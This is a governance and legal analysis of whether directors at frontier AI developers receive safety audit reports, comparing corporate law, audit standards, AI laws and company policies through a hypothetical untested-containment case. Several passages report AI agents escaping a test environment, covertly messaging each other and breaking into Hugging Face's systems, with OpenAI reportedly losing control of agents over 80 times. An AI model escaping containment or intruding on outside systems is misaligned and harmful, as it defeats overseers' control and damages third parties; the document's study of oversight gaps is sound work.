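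For over twenty years, shareholder claims that directors had neglected oversight almost always failed. Then in Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring management to report on it. Managers had received alarming test results, but the board minutes gave no sign that the directors heard of them. The court called food safety "mission critical" for a company that makes only ice cream, and held that general reports on operations did not count as a system for monitoring it.

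The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the audit committee concentrated on financial risk, and that management reported on safety only occasionally, mostly with good news. The judge let the shareholders pursue their claim that the board had no system for monitoring safety, and another that the directors had treated the first crash as a public relations problem. Insurers later paid $237.5 million to settle. In both cases the judges assumed the allegations were true, as they must when deciding whether to dismiss a claim, and neither case went to trial.

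The containment case looks uncomfortably similar to Blue Bell's. A developer's managers know that a critical safeguard is untested, but the directors hear about safety only when the chief executive chooses. If that is the normal arrangement, the directors could face a Marchand claim after an accident, and not having seen the report would do little to protect them. Executives who keep bad news out of board papers for fear of lawsuits could strengthen that claim, because the Blue Bell shareholders built their case largely on what the minutes left out.

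Blue Bell and Boeing, however, worked under detailed safety regulation, and Delaware judges are much less willing to hold directors liable for failing to foresee a business risk. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach thousands of its customers. The full board had allegedly not discussed cybersecurity for 26 months. The judge thought this was poor oversight, but he found neither a breach of law by the company nor bad faith by its directors. A claim over AI containment will therefore be stronger where a statute requires the control. The next section covers the AI-specific laws that determine this.

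Directors can protect themselves with little effort, since they do not have to guarantee that a model is safe. Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Claims Against Directors* notes that the McDonald's directors won because they had made a good-faith effort to respond to reports of misconduct. If a reporting system exists but an officer keeps a report out of it, the directors may have a defence that the officer lacks, because the Delaware Court of Chancery accepted that a board with no reason for suspicion can rely on its officers in good faith. A standing order to send every safety audit to a named committee would put most of the blame for a missing report on whoever withheld it.

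It is unclear whether these duties apply to a body above the board. In a later case about sexual misconduct at another company, the Delaware Court of Chancery let oversight claims proceed against the directors but declined to extend the duty to a group alleged to control the company. The OpenAI Foundation could therefore argue that controlling OpenAI Group PBC does not by itself give it such a duty.

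### What a US stock market listing adds

Listing on a stock exchange subjects a company to several audit rules. Most of them do not cover safety, though a company can easily give the impression that they do. The table shows the rules as of the end of 2025.

| Rule | What it requires | Does it reach a safety audit? |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 10A-3 | Independent directors on the audit committee oversee the outside auditor and set up a channel for complaints about accounting and auditing | No, financial reporting only |
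| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 302 | The chief executive and chief financial officer certify in each quarterly and annual report that they have told the outside auditor and the audit committee about significant control weaknesses | No, financial reporting only |
| SEC rules on disclosure controls | The company collects the information it must publish and passes it to management | Sometimes, but the information need not go to the board |
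| New York Stock Exchange, section 303A.07 | The company has an internal audit function that assesses risk management and controls for management and the audit committee | Possibly, if the audit plan includes safety |
| Nasdaq listing rules | The company has an audit committee that oversees its accounting and financial reporting | No, and they do not require an internal audit function |

Section 302 comes closest to the duty a director would want. It specifies who must disclose problems and to whom, and requires them to sign every quarter. They must also disclose any fraud, however small, by staff with a significant role in the financial controls. But the section covers only control weaknesses that could distort the company's accounts, so a chief executive could sign truthfully while withholding a report that a model's containment was never tested.

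The New York Stock Exchange rule is broader because it refers to risk management in general. The audit committee must meet periodically with the internal auditors without management, which gives the head of audit a regular chance to mention a report that has not reached the board. A newly listed company has a year to set up its internal audit function and may hire an outside firm other than its financial auditor to run it. The rule does not prescribe the audit plan, so a company could comply even if its auditors never examined an AI model.

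Even that rule does not apply to Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia or Anthropic, because all five are listed on Nasdaq, Anthropic since November 2026. Nasdaq proposed a similar rule in 2013 but withdrew it within months, after companies objected. Many Nasdaq companies have internal auditors anyway, partly because they need someone to test their financial controls. A director at one of these five should not assume that Nasdaq has required the company to audit anything beyond those controls.

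None of the rules in the table apply to OpenAI, because it is private. But one federal incentive applies to both private and listed companies. The sentencing guidelines for organisations, which Laster quoted in the McDonald's case, let a convicted company earn credit for an effective compliance programme. The people who run the programme must have "direct access" to the board or one of its committees. However, the guidelines concern crime, and a company can lawfully ignore them and give up the credit.

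### The Global Internal Audit Standards

The rules that best fit the containment case come from the auditors' own profession. The Institute of Internal Auditors' Global Internal Audit Standards took effect on 9 January 2025. They cover every kind of internal audit, so they apply to a safety audit just as they do to an audit of expenses.

The standards start with a charter, which the board approves and which sets out the auditors' mandate, scope and reporting lines. The head of internal audit should report directly to the board, which should approve her plan and budget and authorise her appointment and removal. The board should also meet her without executives present and help her get unrestricted access to records and staff. On her pay, the board need only give senior management its input, so a board that wants full control of the functional reporting line has to go further than the standards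 do.

Several duties then require the head of audit to speak up unasked:

- **Results.** She must report the results of audits to the board and senior management periodically, and for each audit "as appropriate". She also decides who receives the final report.
- **Independence.** At least once a year, she must confirm to the board that internal audit is independent and disclose any incident that may have impaired this. The Institute's model charter spells out that she will disclose interference with what the auditors examine, how they work or what they report.
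- **Accepted risk.** If she concludes that management has accepted more risk than the company's own limits allow, she must raise it with senior management. If they do not resolve it, she must take it to the board.

Given these duties, she can tell the chief executive that he can comment on the draft but does not decide who gets the final version. A request for three weeks is probably not interference in itself. An order to keep the report from the committee would be interference, and she would have to disclose it even if she obeyed it.

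They still leave room for delay. The words "as appropriate" allow her to give the untested containment one line in a quarterly summary to the board. The duty to escalate accepted risk has no deadline, and it depends on the company having set a risk limit. If nobody has decided how much containment risk is tolerable, the chief executive can deny that he has exceeded a limit. The standards call for the board to tell the head of audit which issues it wants to hear about and how often, so the directors can close most of these gaps themselves.

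The standards are weakly enforced. They bind the Institute's members and the auditors it certifies, but they are not law for companies in general. An audit function that claims to follow them needs an outside quality assessment at least every five years. The function also needs the board and senior management to meet their own duties, but the auditor cannot compel either to do so. A director should therefore check that the charter commits the company to the standards, and ask for the latest outside assessment. Safety auditors who sit in a research or security team and have never adopted the standards might not be bound by any of these duties.

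### ISO/IEC 42001

A developer may instead point to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Outside bodies certify companies against it. It also requires internal audits at planned intervals by objective and impartial auditors. They check whether the company's AI management system meets the standard and the company's own requirements, and whether the company has put the system into practice.

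ISO/IEC 42001's internal audit clause requires the company to report audit results to the relevant managers. A separate clause requires top management to consider those results when it reviews the system. Top management means the people who direct the organisation at the highest level, in practice usually the executives. Neither clause gives the audit committee a copy of the results or the auditor a private meeting with directors. In the containment case, the auditors could comply by sending their report to the head of engineering and the chief executive, and the developer could keep its certificate without any director learning that the test was missing.

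## What AI laws and commitments require boards to receive

Some laws and commitments written for AI developers come closer than ISO/IEC 42001 to ensuring that directors receive safety audits. The Accord, which six developers signed in September 2026, names a board committee as the recipient of audit reports but has no legal force. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, auditors also report their conclusions to the board or a similar body, and regulators can put some pressure on developers to comply. California's SB 53 requires large developers to share employees' safety concerns with their directors every quarter, but it does not require them to share audits. New York's RAISE Act does not require any reports to directors. None of the four would clearly stop the chief executive in the containment case from holding the report for three weeks.

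### The White House Accord

President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment, on 29 September 2026. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft is the only one of the seven developers compared earlier that is not on the list. Elon Musk signed for xAI, which had already merged with SpaceX, so the board that has to act is presumably SpaceX's.

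The one-page text describes four layers of controls and audits. Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, partly to make sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls independently. Finally, according to the wording in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company should have an "independent committee of the board of directors" to "oversee and receive reports" from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors. The committee should also ensure that the company fixes any problems they find.

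The wording helps directors because it calls for reports from the people who run or check the controls. If the chief executive condenses an audit into one slide for the committee, it has received the chief executive's report, not the auditor's. In the containment case, the committee should hear from the engineers, the internal auditors and the outside auditor, so a chief executive who wanted to hide the missing test would have to keep all three quiet.

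The rest of the wording is loose. A "report" could be the full audit with its annexes, a two-page summary or a short talk at a meeting. The Accord also sets no deadline for the report, so a three-week delay would not break the commitment.

The Accord also does not define "independent", whereas the SEC rule on audit committees bars members who take consulting fees from the company or are affiliated with it. Under the Accord, Tanaka, the director whose fund also owns part of a rival, could sit on the committee. At SpaceX, independence from the controlling shareholder matters more than independence from management, because Musk has enough votes to remove the committee's members from the board. OpenAI has one board for the company and another for the foundation, and the Accord leaves open which should appoint the committee.

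The Accord defines the internal team just as vaguely and does not require it to be independent of the people who run the controls. A developer could staff the team from its risk or compliance department, which belongs to the second line, and still have no internal audit. The passage on the board committee mentions "internal and external auditors", which suggests that the drafters had internal audit in mind, but a company could read it differently.

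The team's task is also too broad for an auditor, since it includes ensuring that the company fixes problems, whereas auditors normally check whether managers have fixed them. If the head of internal audit is responsible for a fix, she will later have to judge her own work. A board can avoid both difficulties by having management make the fixes and internal audit do the checking.

### What follows if a signatory ignores the Accord

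*Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published by Homeland Security Newswire, objects that in the Accord the companies only "believe" that each of them "should" implement the four layers. The writer's team negotiated binding agreements with companies for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments. A government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement because nobody could show that a company had violated such terms. The companies use the firmer "will" only when they promise to meet regularly about standards.

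This reading is slightly harsh, because the Accord ends by stating that the companies are committed to these steps whether or not a law requires them. Even if that commitment is sincere, it is not enforceable. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the document imposes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that it also sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* found that nobody had announced a way to enforce it.

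The Accord therefore has no direct consequence for a company whose committee receives nothing. A listed company could still face an indirect one if it tells investors that its board committee receives safety audits when the committee does not, because that statement may be misleading under securities law.

Directors can also cite the Accord in a dispute with executives. A committee member who demands an audit under section 220(d) of Delaware's corporation law to do the job the Accord describes would have an obvious purpose. The company would find it awkward to call that purpose improper after its chief executive had signed the Accord.

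### The December 2026 milestones

On 3 December 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories to set dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, gives the milestones from the White House's statement:

- By 31 December 2026, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
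- By 31 January 2027, they committed to have minimum standards for those controls.
- Also by 31 January 2027, each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance with the Accord.

The commitment about the board is the weakest of the three. The companies agreed to hire an auditor, but they will only try to hold a committee meeting. The meeting is meant to review compliance with the Accord, which a committee could do from a checklist that management prepared. The milestones do not call for the committee to read an audit report at the meeting.

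The committee may not have an internal audit report to read. A team formed on 31 December would have a month to plan an audit, carry it out and write it up. The standards for the controls are due on the day the committee meets, so the auditors may have no agreed standards to test against before then. OpenAI is further along with outside assessment. It signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November and presents them as part of its compliance with the Accord, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

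The White House's December statement also differs from the Accord on the outside auditor's job. Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work, while under the statement the internal team and the auditor "monitor model safety". A company could meet the December wording by paying someone to test its models for dangerous capabilities, even if that person never asked whether anyone had tested the containment.

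A committee that wants more from its first meeting can ask in advance for a list of every safety audit finished or under way, the latest full report, and half an hour with the head of internal audit without executives present. It doesn't need the White House's permission for any of these. In the containment case, the committee would learn from the list alone that a draft report exists.

### Commitment 8 of the EU code of practice

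The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on models with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to developers of systemic-risk models, which the chapter's lead drafters assumed would be about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

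Commitment 8 of that chapter deals with who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk. It divides the work into four responsibilities, which closely follow the three lines model with the board added on top:

- Oversight means supervising how the company assesses and reduces the risks.
- Ownership means managing the risks from day to day and responding to serious incidents.
- Support and monitoring means helping the risk owners and checking on them.
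- Assurance means giving the board evidence about whether the whole process is adequate.

The Code presumes that a company has allocated these responsibilities properly if it follows a specified model in which a board committee, such as the risk or audit committee, has oversight. Executives who run research or products own the risks, and a different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them. The head of internal audit or someone in a similar role provides assurance, with the help of an internal audit function and, where appropriate, outside assessors.

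The Code's model is much closer to what a director needs than the Accord's internal team. The Code distinguishes the person who checks the process from the people who run it, and has that person report to the body that supervises the executives. A developer that followed this model would have a reporting line much like the functional one described earlier, although the Code does not cover who sets the auditor's pay or who can dismiss her.

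Still, the Code leaves three gaps. First, the recipient need not be the board. The Code refers to the "management body in its supervisory function", which at a US company would mean the board, but also accepts another suitable independent body, such as a council. A developer could argue that an advisory council of outside experts is enough, even though it has no right to the company's records and cannot dismiss anyone. Directors should ask which body their company has named.

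Second, the auditor must give that body assurance about whether the company's processes are adequate. She might do so in a 60-page report or a one-paragraph letter. In the containment case, she could not honestly call the processes adequate while a central safeguard was untested. But she could call them "adequate, subject to improvements now under way", and the directors would learn very little.

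Third, Commitment 8 sets no date for the assurance. If she provides it once a year, a three-week delay in one report doesn't affect compliance.

The Code's provision on resources may help directors more. It calls for companies to give everyone responsible for systemic risk the resources they need, including access to information. A board committee responsible for oversight can argue that it needs the audit reports to do its job. The argument is strong, but no court or regulator is known to have ruled on it.

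Without waiting for an audit, a director can check how her company applies Commitment 8 by reading its safety and security framework. Every signatory must have a framework in place at least two weeks before it puts a model on the EU market. The framework must describe how the signatory allocates the responsibilities in Commitment 8, so the director can see who provides assurance and to whom. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, has a section on risk responsibility that she could compare with her own company's.

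### Who signed the Code, and how the EU enforces it

By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had signed the whole Code. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Commitment 8. Meta had publicly refused to sign, and Nvidia had not signed.

Meta still has to obey the AI Act. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show compliance by means other than the code. The Act requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft, but its requirements for these models do not mention boards. Meta could therefore comply without sending its directors any safety audit.

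The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, examine models and order a company to withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can impose those fines for breaches of the Act but not of the Code, so it cannot fine a signatory solely because its auditors never report to its board. But the company would find it harder to rely on the Code as proof that it complies with the Act, and it would have to answer if the Commission asked how its board oversees systemic risk. The Commission can also fine a company for giving it incorrect or misleading information, so a developer takes a risk if its framework describes a reporting line to the board that isn't used in practice.

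### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. This section describes the act as the governor signed it in September 2025.

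SB 53 does not require anyone to give directors a safety audit. The only reports it requires for directors are the safety concerns that employees raise through the company's anonymous channel, which the company must share with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. An audit report would reach the board through this channel only if an employee complained about it.

Most of the reports that SB 53 requires go to the public or the state. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days. Untested containment would count as such an incident only if something had gone wrong because of it.

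The state could therefore receive a summary of the company's internal risks before the company's own directors do. Because the law requires these summaries, a director knows they exist and can ask for every one the company has sent, then compare them with the list of internal audits. It would be much more serious than a late report if the company had told the state that its containment was sound while its auditors were writing that nobody had tested it.

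The framework matters even more, because a large developer must comply with its own framework and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The framework has to cover the company's internal governance, but the company decides what it promises, so SB 53 can make the board's access to audits legally enforceable only if the company writes that access into the framework. For example, if the company promises that the audit committee will receive every safety audit in full within ten days, California can penalise it for failing to deliver one. Executives have a reason to prefer vaguer wording, so directors should read the framework before the company publishes it.

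The framework also affects directors' liability, because oversight claims are stronger where a law requires the neglected control. SB 53 does not specifically require a developer to test its containment. But if a developer promises such a test in its framework and does not run it, it has probably broken state law. Shareholders could then argue that the directors failed to monitor compliance with a legal safety duty. If the framework does not mention containment tests, the claim would be more like the failed one against SolarWinds.

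### New York's RAISE Act and three other bills

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not require any reports to a developer's directors. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to name senior staff responsible for compliance, but those staff did not have to be directors or report to any. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to SB 53. The amendments she announced require developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours and create a state office to oversee developers. Lawyers should check whether the amended text adds anything about boards.

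Two California bills on outside reviewers of AI, SB 813 and AB 1405, had not become law at the end of 2025. The version of SB 813 that legislators debated in spring 2025 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with a state agency and follow rules of conduct. Neither bill specified what a developer's own staff must send to its directors.

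Lawyers should separately check the current text of Illinois' SB 315 for a provision that names the directors as recipients of the auditor's report and sets a deadline and a penalty. A duty to hire an auditor, or to send the auditor's report to the state, would not by itself require the developer to give its board the report.

The table compares the Accord, including its December milestones, with the Code and the two state laws. The state-law entries describe the texts as of the end of 2025.

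| Instrument | Who reports to directors | Which directors | Full report or summary | Deadline | If nothing arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Accord | Control teams, internal auditors and outside auditors | An independent board committee | Not specified | None for reports; companies aim for a committee meeting by 31 January 2027 | No penalty |
| EU Code, Commitment 8 | The person responsible for assurance, such as the head of internal audit | The board, its committee or another independent body | Assurance that processes are adequate; form not specified | None | No fine for this alone, but the company may find it harder to show that it complies with the AI Act |
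| California SB 53 | The company, on employees' concerns only | All directors, except any whom the employee accuses | The disclosures and the company's responses; no audits | At least quarterly | No specific penalty for missing audits, unless the company's own framework promises them |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | None | Nothing | None | Nothing, since no duty exists |

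## What boards and committees at the leading developers receive now

The laws and commitments leave most of the detail to the companies, so a director has to check what each developer has promised in its own documents. OpenAI has given one board committee unusually strong powers, including the power to halt a release. But its published promises do not mention internal audit reports, and the committee gets most of its information from executives. Anthropic's policy at the end of 2025 came closer to what a director in the containment case needs, because executives had to give the board the underlying safety reports before going ahead with a model. At Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, audit committees oversee the internal auditors, but their charters do not clearly extend that work to AI safety.

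### The powers of OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group PBC. Its current powers date largely from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, each obtained promises from OpenAI in return for not objecting to the restructuring. The promises to California are in a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025). The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a very similar set.

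Under the memorandum, the committee oversees safety and security practices in model development and deployment at the Foundation and the companies it controls. It can order measures to reduce a risk and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company and the Foundation also had to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

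In the containment case, the committee could use these powers to block the release until engineers had run the missing test. It might also be able to stop the testing of the model, depending on the wording of the contract, which OpenAI has not published. That power would matter more, because an untested barrier can fail long before anyone proposes a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not explained what counts as "safety and security". The coalition also wants OpenAI to release the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority.

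The memorandum also makes delay harder to justify on financial grounds. When the company's directors decide on safety and security, its charter requires them to consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. A director would therefore struggle to defend agreeing to the chief executive's three-week delay to protect a launch date.

### What information reaches the committee

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. Under the memorandum, he can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He also receives everything the company's board regularly receives, plus anything else it receives about safety and security.

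Kolter's right therefore depends on what executives send to the company's board. The memorandum entitles him to see the containment report only if the chief executive gives it to those directors. Only Kolter, as chair, has this right, so the other committee members have to rely on him to share what he receives.

Kolter's right to attend committee meetings may prove more useful. The memorandum requires the company to set up an audit and risk committee of only independent directors. Internal audit reports would normally go to that committee, and he could attend when the head of internal audit presents one. In September 2026, however, Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the committee existed or of who sat on it. The memorandum also does not mention an internal audit function.

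Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's April 2025 rules for managing severe risks, the safety committee can also require reports and information from OpenAI's leadership, and the board can reverse leadership's decisions. The committee's power is broad enough to cover an internal audit report, but the committee has to know that the report exists and request it from the people whose work the auditors criticised.

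The memorandum also requires the company to give the Foundation reasonable access to its employees and resources, free of charge, where the Foundation needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee may be able to use this provision to interview the head of internal audit or borrow an auditor for a month.

If OpenAI broke the memorandum, California's attorney general could take the company to the Superior Court in San Francisco. A committee member probably could not, because the terms apply only to the parties. The Foundation has a stronger remedy because it can replace the company's directors at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

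OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU code, gives directors less. Material changes to the framework go to the safety committee, which can halt a release, and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's models in the EU. OpenAI relies on the subsidiary's directors, not the safety committee, to oversee systemic risk under Commitment 8 of the EU code.

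In its framework, OpenAI promises to tell directors about changes to its rules, but not to send them the results of any check on whether staff follow those rules. OpenAI reviews the framework at least once a year, but the framework does not say that directors receive the review. It also does not mention internal audit. This is a serious omission for directors, because California could have enforced a promise in the framework to send them every safety audit.

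### Two boards with nine directors in common

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical November 2026 assessment by campaigners. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano. Critics object that these nine are supposed to put the mission first at the Foundation while seeking a higher valuation for the company. Not For Private Gain adds that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that OpenAI features on its website as customers.

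The overlap does help with access to audit reports, though, because the nine shared directors can demand a report under section 220(d). Kolter and Christiano, who have the least divided loyalties, cannot, so they have the weakest legal right to the company's records. If executives stalled, the quickest solution would be for one of the nine to demand the report and bring it to the company's board, which would entitle Kolter to it too.

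Christiano joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the memorandum's deadline for having a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI with human interests. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join the safety committee and be a non-voting observer on the company's board.

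An observer can listen and usually ask questions, but access to papers depends on what the company has agreed to. The memorandum guarantees information to the committee's chair but not to its other members, and the announcement does not specify which documents Christiano will receive. He would be wise to get the same terms as Kolter in writing. The announcement also states that, as a government adviser, he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. This restricts his government work and should not affect his role on the committee.

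### The Safety Advisory Group

Inside OpenAI, the most detailed safety reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff. For each model the Preparedness Framework covers, the group reviews a report on what the model can do. If the model may be dangerous enough to need special safeguards, it also reviews a report on how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group then makes a recommendation to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates.

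The group belongs to the second line in the three lines model and does not do the job of internal audit. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, makes the final decisions and can act without the group. The group also oversees the design of the framework and compliance with it, so it would partly be checking its own work.

In the containment case, the group might hear about the missing test well before any director did. Under the framework, the group reports to leadership, but no rule requires its papers to go on to the safety committee. The framework is more specific about employees' access than the committee's. Employees can request a summary of a model's test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive material. A committee could easily ask for a standing order to receive the full results and recommendations.

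These rules may change soon or may already have changed, so a director should check which version is in force. The Preparedness Framework predates the restructuring and does not reflect that there are two boards. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a company post from 18 November 2026, describes a safety review before a model moves to each new stage, from research to internal use to public release. The results "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee, so it is unclear which decisions the committee sees. The post also describes OpenAI's strongest models constantly trying to break out of its research environment as a test, a kind that nobody had run in the containment case. The committee would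 still need someone independent to confirm that these attacks happen as described and that engineers fix the weaknesses they reveal.

Accounts also differ on who prepares the safety assessments. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denies this, according to an update to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026). The newspaper and OpenAI agree that separate senior staff are responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk, and OpenAI added that they all report to its head of safety. The committee should ask who combines their findings, because a weakness that affects several areas could otherwise be missing from every report.

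### The committee's record so far

The best public evidence of how the committee works is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes him as testifying that the committee twice formally requested that a model be delayed. Many other times, he said, it asked for more data before its final review, which also delayed the model. He testified that nobody had pushed back.

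Kolter's testimony is encouraging because it means that the committee sees material before some releases and that OpenAI has waited for its questions. It also suggests that the first set of papers was often incomplete. But Kolter was describing his own committee, and the public does not know which models it delayed, why, or what documents it had read. His testimony does not establish that the committee has ever received an internal audit report.

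The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was a harder test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Staff had seen warning signs for weeks. According to Not For Private Gain's reconstruction, which draws mainly on OpenAI's own reports, a team noticed in May that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the evaluations three days later.

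Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, 19 days after the responders gave their advice. The chief executive in the containment case wants the directors to wait longer than that.

As of September 2026, the public did not know whether anyone had told OpenAI's safety committee about the earlier containment failures. OpenAI has said that the committee would oversee the investigation after the attack. That oversight is useful, but a committee that learns of a problem only after an attack has no chance to prevent the attack.

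The committee may also lack the staff to look for problems itself. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk case that the company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Without its own staff, the committee mostly reads what executives have prepared. Some employees reach directors more directly. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety staff whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, addressed their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the committee.

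### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies, and misled the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are incidents the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

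No court has ruled on California's claims. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He added that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

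The state names the Foundation as a defendant along with the company. In its opening paragraphs, the complaint blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. It does not accuse the directors or the safety committee there of failing in their duties, and the "proper oversight" it describes as lacking is supervision of the tests. The two claims are for unfair business practices and public nuisance, not for breach of the 2025 memorandum.

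Directors still have good reason to follow the case, because if it proceeds, the state can demand internal records that may show who told the committee about the escaped agents and when. OpenAI's board minutes could then get the same attention as Blue Bell's did.

### Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's main safety document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks. Version 3.0, which relies on regular risk reports, replaced the earlier policy in February 2026. The version in force at the end of 2025 is still a useful benchmark because it contained a rule that OpenAI's documents lack.

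Under that version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, decided whether a model's capabilities and safeguards allowed the company to go ahead. If they decided to proceed, they had to share their decision, the underlying report, and the feedback on it from staff and outside experts with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before the company acted.

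That rule set a better deadline than a quarterly report does. Under it, the chief executive in the containment case could still have taken three weeks to fix the problem, but could not have released the model first and informed the directors later. However, the rule covered only reports by the people who evaluated the model or built its safeguards, so a separate internal audit that contradicted those reports would not automatically have gone to anyone.

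Notices of non-compliance could have partly filled that gap. The Responsible Scaling Officer had to tell the board promptly about any breach of the policy that posed a material risk of catastrophic harm, and regularly update the board on other substantial breaches. A missing containment test would have been a breach only if the policy required the test, and the officer would have judged whether the risk was material. Staff could report breaches to the officer anonymously, and complaints about the officer could go to a director. The officer did not have to notify the trustees of breaches.

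The policy also called for an outside review of Anthropic's compliance with its procedures about once a year, and for more frequent internal reviews. The internal reviews were the policy's closest equivalent to a safety audit, but the policy did not require Anthropic to send them to the board.

None of these promises binds Anthropic now unless version 3.0 repeats it. A director or trustee should check whether both bodies receive each risk report in full, including any parts Anthropic withholds from the public. Timing matters just as much, since a report that arrives after a release is of little use in deciding whether to allow it. Directors and trustees should also check who has to report breaches and whether the trustees are now told of them.

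Anthropic's trustees have great power over the board, but they cannot halt a release themselves. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that the Trust had a right to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company, but an audit finding is not such an action. A trustee who could not get a safety audit would have to persuade the directors to share it or threaten to replace them, which seems excessive for a dispute over one report.

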